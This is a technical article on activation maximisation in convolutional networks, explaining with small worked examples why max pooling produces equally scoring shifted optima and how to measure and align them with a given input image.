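# Activation maximisation in convolutional networks with pooling: spatially shifted optima and how to keep a visualisation aligned with an input

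## What activation maximisation does and how a convolutional network treats position

Activation maximisation, often called feature visualisation, is a technique for finding out what a part of a trained neural network responds to. A researcher picks the part, for instance the output for the class "bell pepper" in an image classifier, and a program changes the pixels of an image step by step until that part responds as strongly as it can. Researchers apply the technique mostly to convolutional networks, which run the same small filters over every place in an image. These networks usually also contain pooling layers, which merge the responses from neighbouring places into one number and so discard some of the information about where a pattern was. The finished image can therefore show the right pattern in the wrong place, which matters when comparing it with a particular photograph.

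Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (*Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, 2009) introduced activation maximisation on networks without convolution or pooling. They were surprised to find that most of nine random starting images led to roughly the same pattern for a given unit. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, 2013) applied the technique to a convolutional network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (*Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, 2015) made the images easier to read by applying simple corrections during the search. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (*Feature Visualization*, 2017) compared the methods then in use and published a recipe that later work still draws on.

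It is simpler to search a collection of photographs for the ones that excite the chosen part most, but such photographs are often ambiguous. The survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune, 2019) gives the example of a photograph of a bird on a branch. If it excites a unit, nobody can tell from the photograph alone whether the bird or the branch is responsible. An optimised image can help to separate the two, because the optimisation favours adding a branch only if the branch raises the response.

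### The search

Write x for the image, as a long list of pixel values, and f(x) for the response of the chosen part of the network, the target. The weights of the network stay fixed at the values they reached in training. The task is to find

x* = arg max over x of [ f(x) − λR(x) ]

where R(x) is a regulariser, a number that grows as the image becomes less acceptable in some respect (too much contrast, say), and λ sets how much that counts against the response. The search uses backpropagation, the computation that also trains networks. In training, backpropagation shows how a small change in each weight would alter the error. Here it shows how a small change in each pixel would alter the response.

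```
x ← start image                 random noise, a blank image or a photograph
repeat N times:
    a ← f(x)                    forward pass through the fixed network
    g ← gradient of a − λR(x)   one number for each pixel
    x ← x + η·g                 a step uphill of size η
    x ← r(x)                    optional correction, e.g. rescale or blur
return x
```

The penalty and the correction serve the same purpose, and many recipes use only one. Yosinski and colleagues preferred the correction r because it allows operations that do not correspond to the gradient of any penalty. Erhan and colleagues did not stop until the response had almost stopped growing, while Olah and colleagues set the number of steps, N, to 2,560.

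The loop climbs to a peak near its starting point, but other peaks may be as high or higher. When the target is a class, most authors maximise its raw score, before the final softmax operation turns the scores into probabilities. Simonyan and colleagues explain that maximising the probability could succeed without adding anything that belongs to the class, because the probability also rises when the scores of the other classes fall.

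### Why the search needs constraints

Without a limit on pixel values, the problem may have no solution. Take a unit in the first layer, whose response before any further processing is a weighted sum w·x plus a constant. If w·x is positive, scaling up the image's contrast increases it without limit, so no image is the best one. Erhan and colleagues therefore searched only among images of a fixed norm ρ (the square root of the sum of the squared pixel values), and rescaled the image to that norm after every step. The optimum for the first-layer unit is then x = ρw/‖w‖, a copy of the unit's filter. Simonyan and colleagues instead subtracted λ‖x‖² from the score. For the same unit, the gradient becomes w − 2λx, which is zero at x = w/(2λ), the filter again with its contrast set by λ. Deeper units have no such formula, but their responses can also keep growing with contrast, and the same two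 remedies work.

A limit on size is not enough to make the picture readable. Nguyen and colleagues show an image optimised from noise for the "bell pepper" output of a standard classifier. The network labels it a bell pepper, but a person sees only fine-grained noise, with values that alternate rapidly from one pixel to the next. A related problem arises when the search starts from a photograph, because an alteration that a person hardly notices can completely change the network's label, for example from school bus to ostrich. Researchers call a picture altered this way an adversarial example.

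The fine patterns seem to have more than one cause. Olah and colleagues point to layers that move their filter or window in steps of more than one pixel. Suppose a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time. Along a row, it covers every second pixel twice and the pixels between them once, so the gradient adds up two contributions at some pixels and one at their neighbours. This produces a checkerboard pattern, and each further layer of this kind adds its own. Yosinski and colleagues tentatively offer a different explanation. In the first layer of the networks they measured, the five edge filters for the coarsest patterns had an average activation of 90, and the five for the finest patterns had an average of 5.4. If the next layer compensates with larger weights on the fine filters, those weights also multiply the gradient as it passes back to the pixels, and the search adds too much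 fine detail. The two explanations are compatible, and Olah and colleagues say they do not fully understand the effect.

Total variation, a penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels, and a slight blur every few steps both act directly on fine detail, but they also weaken genuine edges. Yosinski and colleagues added L2 decay and two kinds of clipping. L2 decay multiplies the whole image by a number just below one, which keeps a few extreme pixels from dominating. Clipping sets to zero the pixels that are faint or that contribute little to the response. Without it, the background fills with weak patterns that each raise the response a little, because almost every pixel has some gradient. After trying 300 random combinations of settings, they judged the best single one to be a very weak decay with a light blur every fourth step and no clipping.

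Other methods change the search more deeply. Applying small random shifts (called jitter), rotations and changes of scale to the image before each step favours patterns that still excite the target after such changes. A generator, a second network trained to produce realistic images, can restrict the search to such images, but it is then hard to tell which details come from the network under study and which from the generator. Olah and colleagues describe the image by its spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, and scale the frequencies so that fine detail builds up more slowly. They note that this leaves the peaks where they were but can change which peak the search reaches.

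Most of these constraints do not depend on position. Shifting an image does not change its norm or, apart from effects at the border, its total variation. Any preference for a position has to come from the network, the target or the starting image.

### Convolution and pooling on a small grid

A five-by-five pixel image is enough to show how a convolutional network handles position. The one below contains a single pattern, two bright pixels on a diagonal, in its top left corner.

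```
image            filter        response map

1 0 0 0 0         1 -1         1 0 0 0
0 1 0 0 0        -1  1         0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0                      0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0        bias -1       0 0 0 0
0 0 0 0 0
```

Convolution lays the filter over each two-by-two patch in turn, multiplies the overlapping numbers and adds the products. At the top left the sum is 1 + 1 = 2. The network then adds a constant called the bias, here −1, which gives 1. One step down and to the right, the filter covers only one of the bright pixels, and the result is 1 − 1 = 0. The result is negative everywhere else, and the next operation, the ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. The resulting map is zero except for a single 1 at the location of the pattern.

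Each number in the map is a unit. The whole map, which holds one filter's responses at all positions, is a channel, and a real layer has many channels. A unit's receptive field is the region of the image that can affect it, here two by two pixels. The stride of a layer is the distance in input pixels between the receptive fields of neighbouring units, and in this map it is 1.

Pooling divides the map into four windows of two by two units and reduces each to one number. Max pooling keeps the largest response, and average pooling takes the mean. Global average pooling takes the mean over the entire map, giving one number for the channel. After pooling with the small windows, a unit has a receptive field of three by three pixels, and the stride has grown to 2. The table shows the top row of each map as the pattern moves to the right, since all the other rows stay at zero.

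| Pattern moved right by | Response map | Max pooling | Average pooling | Global average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 pixels | 1 0 0 0 | 1 0 | 0.25 0 | 0.0625 |
| 1 pixel | 0 1 0 0 | 1 0 | 0.25 0 | 0.0625 |
| 2 pixels | 0 0 1 0 | 0 1 | 0 0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 3 pixels | 0 0 0 1 | 0 1 | 0 0.25 | 0.0625 |

The response map is equivariant to shifts, meaning that when the pattern moves, the response moves by the same amount. The global average is invariant, meaning that it stays the same wherever the pattern moves. The pooled maps are between the two. A shift from 0 to 1 pixel leaves them unchanged, a shift from 1 to 2 pixels moves the response into the next window, and a shift by exactly the stride always moves it by one unit. Formally, for a shift T of the image, a layer φ is invariant if φ(Tx) = φ(x) and equivariant if φ(Tx) = T′φ(x), where T′ is the corresponding shift of the map. Both properties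 hold only as long as the pattern stays clear of the borders.

The backward pass runs through the same layers in reverse, and Simonyan and colleagues give the rule for each. Max pooling sends the gradient only to the position that held the maximum, and the record of that position is called the switch. The gradient passes through the ReLU only where the ReLU's input was positive, and convolution spreads it over the pixels, weighted by the filter. If the target is the top left unit after max pooling and the pattern is in its first position, the gradient is 1, −1, −1, 1 on the four pixels of the corner and zero on the other 21. A step along the gradient brightens the two bright pixels and darkens the two beside them, which strengthens the pattern where it already is.

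Real networks repeat these operations many times. In the network that Yosinski and colleagues studied, the fifth convolutional layer has 256 channels of 13 by 13 units. The input image is 227 pixels wide, so neighbouring receptive fields are about 16 or 17 pixels apart. One of the channels responds to human, cat and lion faces, and its map still shows roughly where the face is in the image. A researcher can maximise one unit in such a channel or the whole channel, and Olah and colleagues mostly maximised whole channels.

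### Current uses and the practical question

The method is still in regular use. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, ran it for 1,000 steps per image on three convolutional networks and on a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them by attention. With MobileNet, a small convolutional network, the image for the class "ladybug" tends to contain several ladybirds. Zhu and Cangelosi take this as a sign that the network relies on local features, which may be right. Another possible cause is that MobileNet averages its last feature maps over all positions before it classifies, so each additional insect can raise that average wherever it appears.

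Other recent work applies the method to features that no single unit represents. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained one on the activations of ResNet-18, an image classifier, and maximised the features it found. Starting from random noise, the image for one feature first developed circular shapes and then the dimpled surface of a golf ball. This autoencoder takes as input the 512 numbers left after the final average pooling, so its features have no map of positions, and Flovik computes a separate heatmap to show where a feature arises in a photograph.

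Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, trained a convolutional network on more than 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from the cells of people with Parkinson's disease and healthy donors. They chose a convolutional network because its local receptive fields tie each activation to a region of the image, and they preserved this positional information by applying the autoencoder separately at every point of a 64 by 64 map. To check what a feature represents, they compared real images with images produced by activation maximisation, each shown with a map of where the feature is active. The synthetic images matched structures that biologists recognise, such as mitochondria and lysosomes crowded around the nucleus.

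A comparison of this kind is made by eye and by type of structure, so the pattern in the synthetic image need not lie where the structure lies in the real one. But many users have a particular image in which a unit responds strongly in one place, such as near the left edge, and want to see what caused the response drawn in that same place, so that they can overlay the two pictures. The class image of Simonyan and colleagues shows a pattern but belongs to no particular photograph. Their saliency map, which is the size of the gradient at each pixel of a given photograph, shows where the score is sensitive but does not draw the pattern. To get both the pattern and its location in one picture, the user has to make the search end at an optimum in the right place.

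## Why pooling makes shifted images equally good

The smallest network that shows the effect has one filter and one max-pooling window, and its optima can all be found with a few lines of algebra. The calculations with small filters below do not come from a published source, but readers can check them by hand.

### One filter and one pooling window

Let x be a row of pixels and w a filter that fits into the row at P positions. Write w_p for the filter placed at position p, with zeros for all the other pixels, so that the response at that position is w_p·x. Max pooling over the P positions gives

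f(x) = max over p of w_p·x

and the search looks for the image that makes f(x) largest among all images with a norm of at most 1.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w_p·x is at most ‖w_p‖‖x‖, with equality only when x is a positive multiple of w_p. Moving a filter does not change its norm, so with ‖x‖ limited to 1, neither a single response nor the maximum over positions can exceed ‖w‖. An image reaches ‖w‖ only if it equals w_p/‖w‖ for some position p, so there are exactly P such images, each a copy of the same filter at a different position. Replacing the limit on the norm with the penalty λ‖x‖² also gives P copies, with a contrast that depends on λ. Adding a bias and a ReLU between the filter and the pooling does not change the result either, as long as ‖w‖ plus the bias is positive.

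The filter w = (1, 2, −1) fits at four positions in a row of six pixels, and its norm is √6 ≈ 2.449.

```
position of       image before scaling       max-pooled
the copy          to norm 1                  response

1                 1  2 -1  0  0  0           2.449
2                 0  1  2 -1  0  0           2.449
3                 0  0  1  2 -1  0           2.449
4                 0  0  0  1  2 -1           2.449

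average of        1  3  2  2  1 -1           1.118
all four
```

The four copies score the same, so the score gives no reason to prefer one of them. The pooled number does not include the winning position either. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) therefore treats the record of winning positions as information that the network's output does not contain.

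The last row shows what a user would get by running the search many times and averaging the images to try to remove noise. After rescaling to norm 1, the average gives the same response at all four positions, less than half the maximum. The filter's bright, brighter, dark sequence has become a broad bright band. Averaging only two copies also lowers the score considerably. The copies at positions 1 and 4 do not overlap, so their average preserves both patterns, but the limit on the norm reduces each to 71% of its contrast, and the score falls to 1.732.

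Cadena, Weis and colleagues tried this on VGG-19, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*. For each unit they produced a set of images that all excited it strongly but were as different from each other as possible. They then averaged the images in all 15 pairs, rescaled the results to the original norm and measured the response again. Units that respond to textures lost much of their activation, as the four-copy example would suggest, while units tuned to shapes lost little. Whether averaging destroys the pattern therefore depends on how the layers below the unit combine positions.

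### Max pooling and average pooling

Average pooling in the same small network gives the mean of the four responses, (w_1 + w_2 + w_3 + w_4)·x/4. This is a single weighted sum of the pixels, so it has a single optimum, the sum of the four shifted filters scaled to norm 1. That optimum is the blurred image from the last row of the example, which scores poorly under max pooling.

With average pooling, the optimum fills the whole window, so there is no position to choose. The same applies when the target is the mean of a whole channel. Real networks usually have a ReLU before the averaging, which adds lower local maxima, although the blurred image still scores highest, at 1.118. One of these local maxima is (1, 3, 2, 1, −1, 0), which scores 1.000. It makes the response at position 4 negative, so the ReLU sets that response to zero. A search that starts near this image will stop there.

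The closest published result concerns a third kind of pooling, which squares the responses and adds them up. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) proves that, among images of norm 1, a plain wave at the filter's strongest frequency excites such a unit most. The proof assumes circular convolution, in which a filter that runs off one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge, and it leaves aside the case in which the filter's strongest component is a constant. The wave can have any phase, so the optima form a continuous family whose members differ only by a shift.

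The six-pixel row can show all three kinds side by side, although its convolution is not circular. The wave-like image in the table is (1, 2, −2, −2, 1, 0), scaled like all the images to norm 1.

| Pooling | One copy of the filter | Blurred average | Wave-like image | Optima |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 2.449 | 1.118 | 1.871 | four separate copies |
| Average | 0.510 | 1.118 | 0 | the blurred average only |
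| Sum of squares | 6.167 | 5 | 7 | a continuous family |

Under the sum of squares, the wave-like image moved one pixel to the right also scores 7, and so does every mixture of the two after rescaling. A search could therefore move from one to the other without lowering the score. Under max pooling, any mixture of two of the four copies scores less than either copy, so no such path connects them.

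### How the start decides the position

The four peaks are separate, so the search ends at one of them, and in this small network the start image alone determines which. Max pooling passes the gradient only to the position p with the largest response, so the gradient is w_p. A step of size η adds ηw_p to the image, which raises the response at p by η‖w‖² and changes the response at any other position q by η times w_p·w_q. That product is smaller than ‖w‖² because a filter is never a multiple of its own shifted copy. Each step therefore widens the gap between the response at p and the others. Rescaling the image to a fixed norm multiplies all the responses by the same number, which keeps their order. The response at p therefore remains the largest, and the image approaches the copy of the filter at p.

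For w = (1, 2, −1), the product w_p·w_q is 6 if the positions are the same, −1 if they are two pixels apart and 0 if they are one or three pixels apart. The table shows a search that starts from the faint image (0.2, 0.1, −0.1, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1) with a step size of 0.1.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | −0.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| After one step | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
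| After two steps | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.3 | 1.8 |
| End | 0 | −0.41 | 0 | 2.45 |

The response at position 4 starts only 0.1 higher than the response at position 1. If the last pixel of the start image were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the response at position 4 would be 0.4. Position 1 would then have the highest response, and the finished pattern would lie three pixels further left. A small amount of noise can therefore decide where the pattern forms when two positions have nearly equal responses.

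Starting from a blank image makes all the responses equal, so the result depends on how the software handles ties. *On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) compares two ways of computing the gradient of a maximum shared by several entries. The standard libraries assign the whole gradient to the first tied entry, so the gradient for (1, 1, 1, 1) is (1, 0, 0, 0). The alternative divides it equally, giving each entry 0.25.

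In the six-pixel example without a ReLU, the standard rule always leads from a blank image to the leftmost copy. In two dimensions, it favours the top left corner of the window. A user might mistake this programming convention for a preference that the network learned. Dividing the gradient equally among the tied responses would do worse here. The gradient would be (1, 3, 2, 2, 1, −1)/4, which raises all four responses by the same amount. In exact arithmetic, the tie would never break, and the search would end at the blurred average. Ties can also occur in photographs, because areas of identical pixels, such as a plain background, produce identical responses.

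The proof that the position that first has the largest response keeps it does not extend to deeper networks, where a single step changes the responses of many filters at once and a different position can end up with the largest response. Some of the corrections described earlier can also change the order. A blur, for example, weakens some patterns more than others. L2 decay cannot change the order because it scales the whole image.

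### Stacked pooling layers

Deep networks pool several times. VGG-16, a close relative of VGG-19, has five blocks of convolutions, each followed by a max-pooling layer. Each pooling window is two by two units and moves in steps of two, so each pooling layer doubles the distance in input pixels between neighbouring units. The first layer therefore takes the maximum over positions one pixel apart in the input, and the later ones over positions 2, 4, 8 and 16 pixels apart.

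Following one path from a unit after the fifth pool back to the image means making one such choice at each pool. Measured from the leftmost path, the total offset is

b₁ + 2b₂ + 4b₃ + 8b₄ + 16b₅

where each b is 0 or 1. These are the binary numbers from 0 to 31, so the path can end at any of 32 neighbouring pixels in a row, or at any of 1,024 pixels in two dimensions. This count follows from the strides alone and says nothing yet about the strength of the response at each offset.

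A pattern cannot always move by up to 31 pixels without changing the response, because a pooling layer absorbs a shift only if the large values stay inside their windows, as they did when the pattern on the five-by-five grid first moved by one pixel. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives an example in which they do not. Pooling the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 in pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1. If the row moves by one pixel, which is less than the width of the pooling window, every pair contains a 1 and the result is 1, 1, 1, 1. A filter (1, −1) in the next layer would respond with 1 to the first result and with 0 to the second.

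The same thing can happen at each of the five pools. Zhang tested this in a smaller VGG network trained on low-resolution images by comparing each layer's maps for shifted and unshifted images. Up to the first pool, the maps moved exactly with the image. After it, they did so only when the shift was a multiple of two pixels, and each further pool doubled that number.

From this we can tell which ties the architecture of VGG-16 guarantees. Just before the fifth pool, neighbouring units are 16 pixels apart, so shifting the image by 16 pixels moves the map by exactly one unit. Away from the borders, if a pattern excites the left unit of a pooling window, the same pattern 16 pixels further right excites the right unit equally, and the pooled response is exactly the same. The architecture does not guarantee a tie at any of the other 30 offsets in the row, where the pattern may score almost as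 much or far less, depending on the filters the network has learned.

### Parts that move separately

So far the pattern has moved as a whole. With two layers, its parts can also move independently of one another. Suppose a filter in the second layer has positive weights v₁ and v₂ on two pooled units. Each of these units takes the maximum over its own window, so each can have its copy of w wherever the start image happens to favour it. If the copies are at positions p and q, the best image for this arrangement is proportional to v₁w_p + v₂w_q, and its score is the norm of that sum:

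√( (v₁² + v₂²)‖w‖² + 2v₁v₂ w_p·w_q )

If the two copies do not overlap, w_p·w_q is zero and the score is the same wherever they lie. With P positions in each window, there are then P² exactly equal optima. If the copies overlap, the last term usually raises or lowers the score a little.

The six-pixel row illustrates both cases. Suppose the first window covers positions 1 and 2, the second covers positions 3 and 4, and v₁ = v₂ = 1.

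| First copy at | Second copy at | Image before scaling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1, 2, −1, 1, 2, −1 | 3.464 |
| 2 | 3 | 0, 1, 3, 1, −1, 0 | 3.464 |
| 1 | 3 | 1, 2, 0, 2, −1, 0 | 3.162 |
| 2 | 4 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 2, −1 | 3.162 |

In the first row the copies lie side by side. In the second they overlap at two pixels, but the products at those pixels cancel, so the score is the same. In the last two rows the dark end of one copy falls on the bright beginning of the other, which lowers the score by 9%. All four images are peaks where a search can stop. Only the last two are shifted versions of each other, because the copies are three pixels apart in the first row, one in the second and two in the others.

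If a weight in the second filter is negative, the score is highest when the pattern is absent from the entire window, so the pattern has no optimal position there.

The number of possible arrangements grows quickly with the number of parts. If a filter has three by three positive weights, each applied to a pooled unit whose maximum can come from any of four positions, there are 4⁹, or 262,144, arrangements for a single channel. In practice neighbouring copies overlap, so most of these arrangements will not score exactly the same. In a network like VGG-16, the last pooling layer lets the whole pattern shift in steps of 16 pixels, while the first lets small edges shift independently by a single pixel. Sliding a finished visualisation across a photograph can correct the large shift but not the small rearrangements.

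Cadena and colleagues construct a unit of this type that detects the top left corner of a shape. It adds the outputs of two detectors, one for a horizontal edge and one for a vertical edge. Each detector sums the squared outputs of two filters a quarter of a wave apart, a standard model of certain cells in the visual cortex. The unit still responds strongly when the horizontal edge moves up or down or the vertical edge moves left or right. Because the detectors use squares instead of a maximum, mixtures of strongly exciting images also excite the unit strongly. Cadena and colleagues suggest that this explains the shape units in VGG-19 that tolerated averaging. The explanation fits their measurements, but VGG-19 uses max pooling, so its filters would have to approximate the squares in some other way.

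### Why most ties are only approximate

Subsampling, like overlap between parts, causes small differences in score. Zhang points out that ordinary max pooling first takes the maximum over every possible window, one position at a time, and then keeps only every second result. Only the first operation preserves shifts exactly. In signal processing, the problem with the second is called aliasing. If the samples are too far apart for the detail in a signal, their values change with the exact position of the grid. The usual remedy is to blur the signal before taking fewer samples. With a blur between the two operations, the row from the earlier example gives 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 before the shift and 0.75 everywhere after it, so the results still differ, but by much less than before.

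Average pooling already includes this kind of blur, and *Stride and Translation Invariance in CNNs* (2021) favours it over max pooling in this respect. Blurring brings the scores of nearby positions closer together but does not make distant ones equal. *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?* (Lee, Yang and Wang, 2020) found that blurring suppresses fluctuations over a few pixels in trained networks but does not visibly improve their tolerance of large shifts.

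A convolution that moves in steps of more than one pixel also subsamples, but without taking a maximum first, which can remove optima. If the filter (1, 2, −1) moves two pixels at a time, it covers only positions 1 and 3 of the six-pixel row. A copy of the filter at either position still scores 2.449, but the other two of the four equal optima are lost. A copy at position 2 or 4 scores zero, because the dot product of the filter with a copy of itself shifted by one or three pixels is zero. MobileNet-v2 relies on such convolutions and has no max pooling, according to Zhang's comparison of architectures, whereas VGG subsamples only by max pooling. The derivation for max pooling therefore applies much more directly to VGG than to MobileNet-v2.

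The filter also affects how closely shifted images tie. In *On the Shift Invariance of Max Pooling Feature Maps* (2022), Leterme, Polisano and colleagues studied filters that look like short stretches of a wave, which are common in the first layer of trained networks. As such a pattern moves, the filter's response at a fixed position rises and falls, but the maximum over a window stays nearly constant if one of the window's positions is always close to a crest. The researchers proved that this holds under certain conditions on the filter's frequency and orientation, and confirmed in experiments that some filters give much more stable results than others. They also note that earlier proofs that invariance grows with depth apply to continuous signals, and that subsampling in real networks may greatly weaken this invariance.

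The borders of the image cause further differences. Many networks surround each map with zeros so that a filter can cover the edge. One zero at each end of the six-pixel row adds two positions, at which one of the three filter weights falls on the padding and has no effect. The best image for either position scores √5 (2.236), which is 91% of the maximum. Saxe and colleagues quantified a similar effect for the sum of squares. Without circular convolution, a plain wave is no longer exactly optimal, but its distance from the optimum shrinks in proportion as the region the unit covers widens.

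In a deep network, the border can affect almost every unit. The filter sizes and strides of VGG-16 give each unit after the fifth pool a receptive field 212 pixels wide, and the standard input is 224 pixels wide. Only the central unit of the 49 in that map has a receptive field completely inside the image. For the others, moving the pattern also changes how much of it the padding cuts off.

A trained network may weight some positions more than others. Cadena and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a visual cell that pools over several filters with slightly irregular weights and spacing. The response stays above 80% of its maximum however far the pattern moves, but only one position gives the maximum. They ran an ordinary search from six random starts, and four ended at that position.

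In that model, intermediate positions also score well, so the search can often move gradually towards the best one. This is harder when max pooling produces separate copies. The image halfway between the copies at positions 1 and 4 scores only 71% of the maximum, so a search that begins near one copy would have to lose much of its score before reaching the other. The search can therefore end at a slightly weaker copy, unless a stronger copy nearby is so similar that strengthening one also strengthens the other.

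## Measuring the spread of optima in a trained network

The architecture guarantees equal scores at only a few offsets, and the learned filters determine the score everywhere else. Finding how far a particular unit's optima spread therefore requires measuring the spread in the trained network.

### A measuring procedure

The measurement needs one target, many searches that differ only in their random start image, and a way to compare the finished images. The target should be a single unit, because an image that maximises a whole channel tends to repeat the same pattern across the whole image.

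```
for each random start s:
    x[s] ← image that the search reaches from s
    a[s] ← response of the unit to x[s]
best ← run with the highest response
for each run s:
    d[s] ← offset that best aligns x[best] with x[s]
    c[s] ← correlation of the two images at that offset
for each offset t:
    r[t] ← response to x[best] moved by t pixels, divided by a[best]
```

The response a[s] excludes the regulariser's penalty so that it shows whether the unit itself responds more strongly at one position than at another. A small number of starts can easily miss an optimum. If 5% of random starts lead to a certain position, 4 runs will miss it 81% of the time, and 24 runs will still miss it 29% of the time.

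The displacement d[s] comes from cross-correlation, which slides one image over the other, multiplies the overlapping pixels at each offset and adds the products. For images a and b, after subtracting the mean colour from both, the correlation at offset d is

c(d) = Σ over u of a(u)·b(u + d) / (‖a‖‖b‖)

where u runs over the pixels. The offset with the largest c is the displacement. The value of c at that offset shows how similar the images are once they are aligned, and 1 means that they differ only by a shift. The table applies this to three pairs of six-pixel images from the previous section, without subtracting a mean. The two images in each pair excite their target equally.

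| First image | Second image | c without a shift | Best offset | c at best offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, −1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, −1 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 0, 2, −1, 0 | 0, 1, 2, 0, 2, −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, −1, 1, 2, −1 | 0, 1, 3, 1, −1, 0 | −0.17 | 2 or −2 | 0.5 |

Without alignment, all three pairs look unrelated. Alignment shows that the first two pairs each contain the same picture in two places. In the third pair, one part of the pattern has moved a pixel to the right and the other a pixel to the left. No single offset can undo both shifts, and the two best offsets match neither of them. A displacement is therefore only meaningful if the correlation at that offset is high. If it is low, aligning small regions separately may show which parts have moved. Repetitive textures are a separate problem because they match equally well at several offsets.

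The last loop shifts one optimum pixel by pixel and records the response as a translation curve. For the single filter with max pooling over four positions, the curve is flat while the shifted optimum stays inside the pooling window and drops to zero once it leaves. In a deep network with several pooling layers, the curve can dip at intermediate offsets and recover when the shift matches the stride.

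Each shift uncovers a strip of pixels at the edge, and the simplest solution is to fill it with the mean colour. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs*, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) instead tile the image into a mosaic, shift the mosaic and cut out the centre. This works well for photographs because it leaves no blank strip, but with a visualisation it can bring a second copy of the pattern into view as the first one leaves.

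A high point on the curve may not be an optimum. The user can check by restarting the search from the shifted image. If the pattern stays where it is, there is a separate peak at or near that position. If it drifts back, the unit still responds strongly to the shifted pattern, but there is no separate peak there.

### Repeated runs of the same search

Mahendran and Vedaldi repeated a related kind of search, called inversion, many times. Inversion looks for an image that reproduces all the activations that a given photograph causes in a layer, whereas activation maximisation makes a single number as large as possible. They started every search from random noise, so the photograph's activations were the only information available about it. For each layer of AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier from 2012, they inverted 24 photographs from 24 starts each. They measured the error as

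‖Φ(x) − Φ(x₀)‖² / ‖Φ(x₀)‖²

where Φ(x₀) stands for the layer's activations for the photograph and Φ(x) for its activations for the reconstruction. The standard deviation of this error across starts was about 0.02 or less, except under the strongest regularisation. With weak enough regularisation, the error itself was between 0.1 and 0.2, so different starts led to almost equally good reconstructions.

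The exception affects the deepest layers most, because Mahendran and Vedaldi recommend the strongest regularisation there to make the images readable. For these layers they rely on a looser test of whether the network gives the reconstruction the same label as the photograph. With suitable regularisation, the labels matched for more than 80% of the reconstructions in most cases.

Reconstructions with similar errors can still have their patterns in different places. Mahendran and Vedaldi examined this by eye, using four reconstructions of each of three pictures from three layers of VGG-16. In the fifth block of convolutions, the reconstructions of a spoonbill differ slightly in pose, most visibly in the legs. In the second fully connected layer, which comes after all the pooling, the reconstructions of the spoonbill and of a monkey contain several copies of the animal or its parts, in different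 positions and sizes. The monkey's eye is about 20% larger than in the original. Cross-correlation over shifts alone would underestimate the similarity of such images, so at this depth the comparison also has to include different sizes.

We can infer little from these results about how far the optima of a single unit spread. The activations of a convolutional layer form maps, so a reconstruction with the animal in a very different place would not match them. A single unit's target is one number, so it does not constrain position in this way. For activation maximisation itself, Mahendran and Vedaldi show the results of four starts for each of five units across three networks. One unit produces four different versions of a vehicle wheel. They describe the variation as a mixture of geometric and style changes, but do not measure either.

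### Searching for variety on purpose

Random restarts only reveal the optima that the search happens to reach. Cadena and colleagues instead optimised six images together and rewarded them for being different. Their objective is

Σ f(xᵢ) + α Σ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ)

The first term sums the unit's responses to the six images. The second term favours realistic images, because P is the probability that a separate model of natural images assigns to each image. The third term is the distance between the two most similar images, which Cadena and colleagues measure by comparing activations in the preceding convolutional layer.

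They use the smallest distance between images because the average can be large even when some images are the same. Suppose a unit responds equally to a wave of any phase. Three images at one phase and three at the opposite phase have a large average distance but show only two phases. Maximising the smallest distance spaces the six images 60 degrees apart, covering the whole range of phases.

The weight λ controls the trade-off between variety and response. Cadena and colleagues doubled it repeatedly, from 0.02 to 20.48, and kept the largest value for which the average response stayed above 80% of the maximum for their model of a visual cell, or above 90% for units in trained networks. They chose the 90% threshold by looking at the images, so the measured variety depends partly on their judgement.

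For the model cell from the previous section, four of six ordinary runs had found the same image, although the cell responds strongly at every phase. With λ = 2, the six images spread evenly over all the phases. Larger values led the search to images that excited the cell less. For a model cell that responds to only one phase, the images did not gain comparable variety while keeping the response high.

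Cadena and colleagues then applied the method to VGG-19. In the first layer of the third block, the smallest distance between two images at least doubled compared with ordinary restarts, and for some units it grew a hundredfold. The average response fell by no more than 10%. This is strong evidence that random restarts understate the variety of images that excite a unit. The hundredfold figure is less impressive than it sounds, because if two ordinary runs end at nearly the same image, their distance is close to zero and even moderate variety gives a very large ratio. The distance also includes differences in colour, size and orientation, so it does not measure displacement in pixels.

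To examine position separately, Cadena and colleagues optimised a texture twice as wide as the unit's receptive field. They maximised the unit's average response to all receptive-field-sized crops of the texture, with each crop faded out towards its edges. They defined the shift-invariance index as the average response to these crops divided by the average response to the six varied images. An index near 1 means the texture excites the unit about as strongly as the varied images do, wherever the crop is taken.

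One unit in the third block of VGG-19 responds to a dark grid on a brighter background wherever the lines fall. Another responds to a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field and is sensitive to the shape's position. Cadena and colleagues call the first a texture detector and the second a shape detector, and they found a range of units between these extremes. Units in deeper layers tended to have a lower index. A low index does not rule out a tolerance of a few pixels, because the crops also include much larger shifts. The translation curve is better for finding small tolerances.

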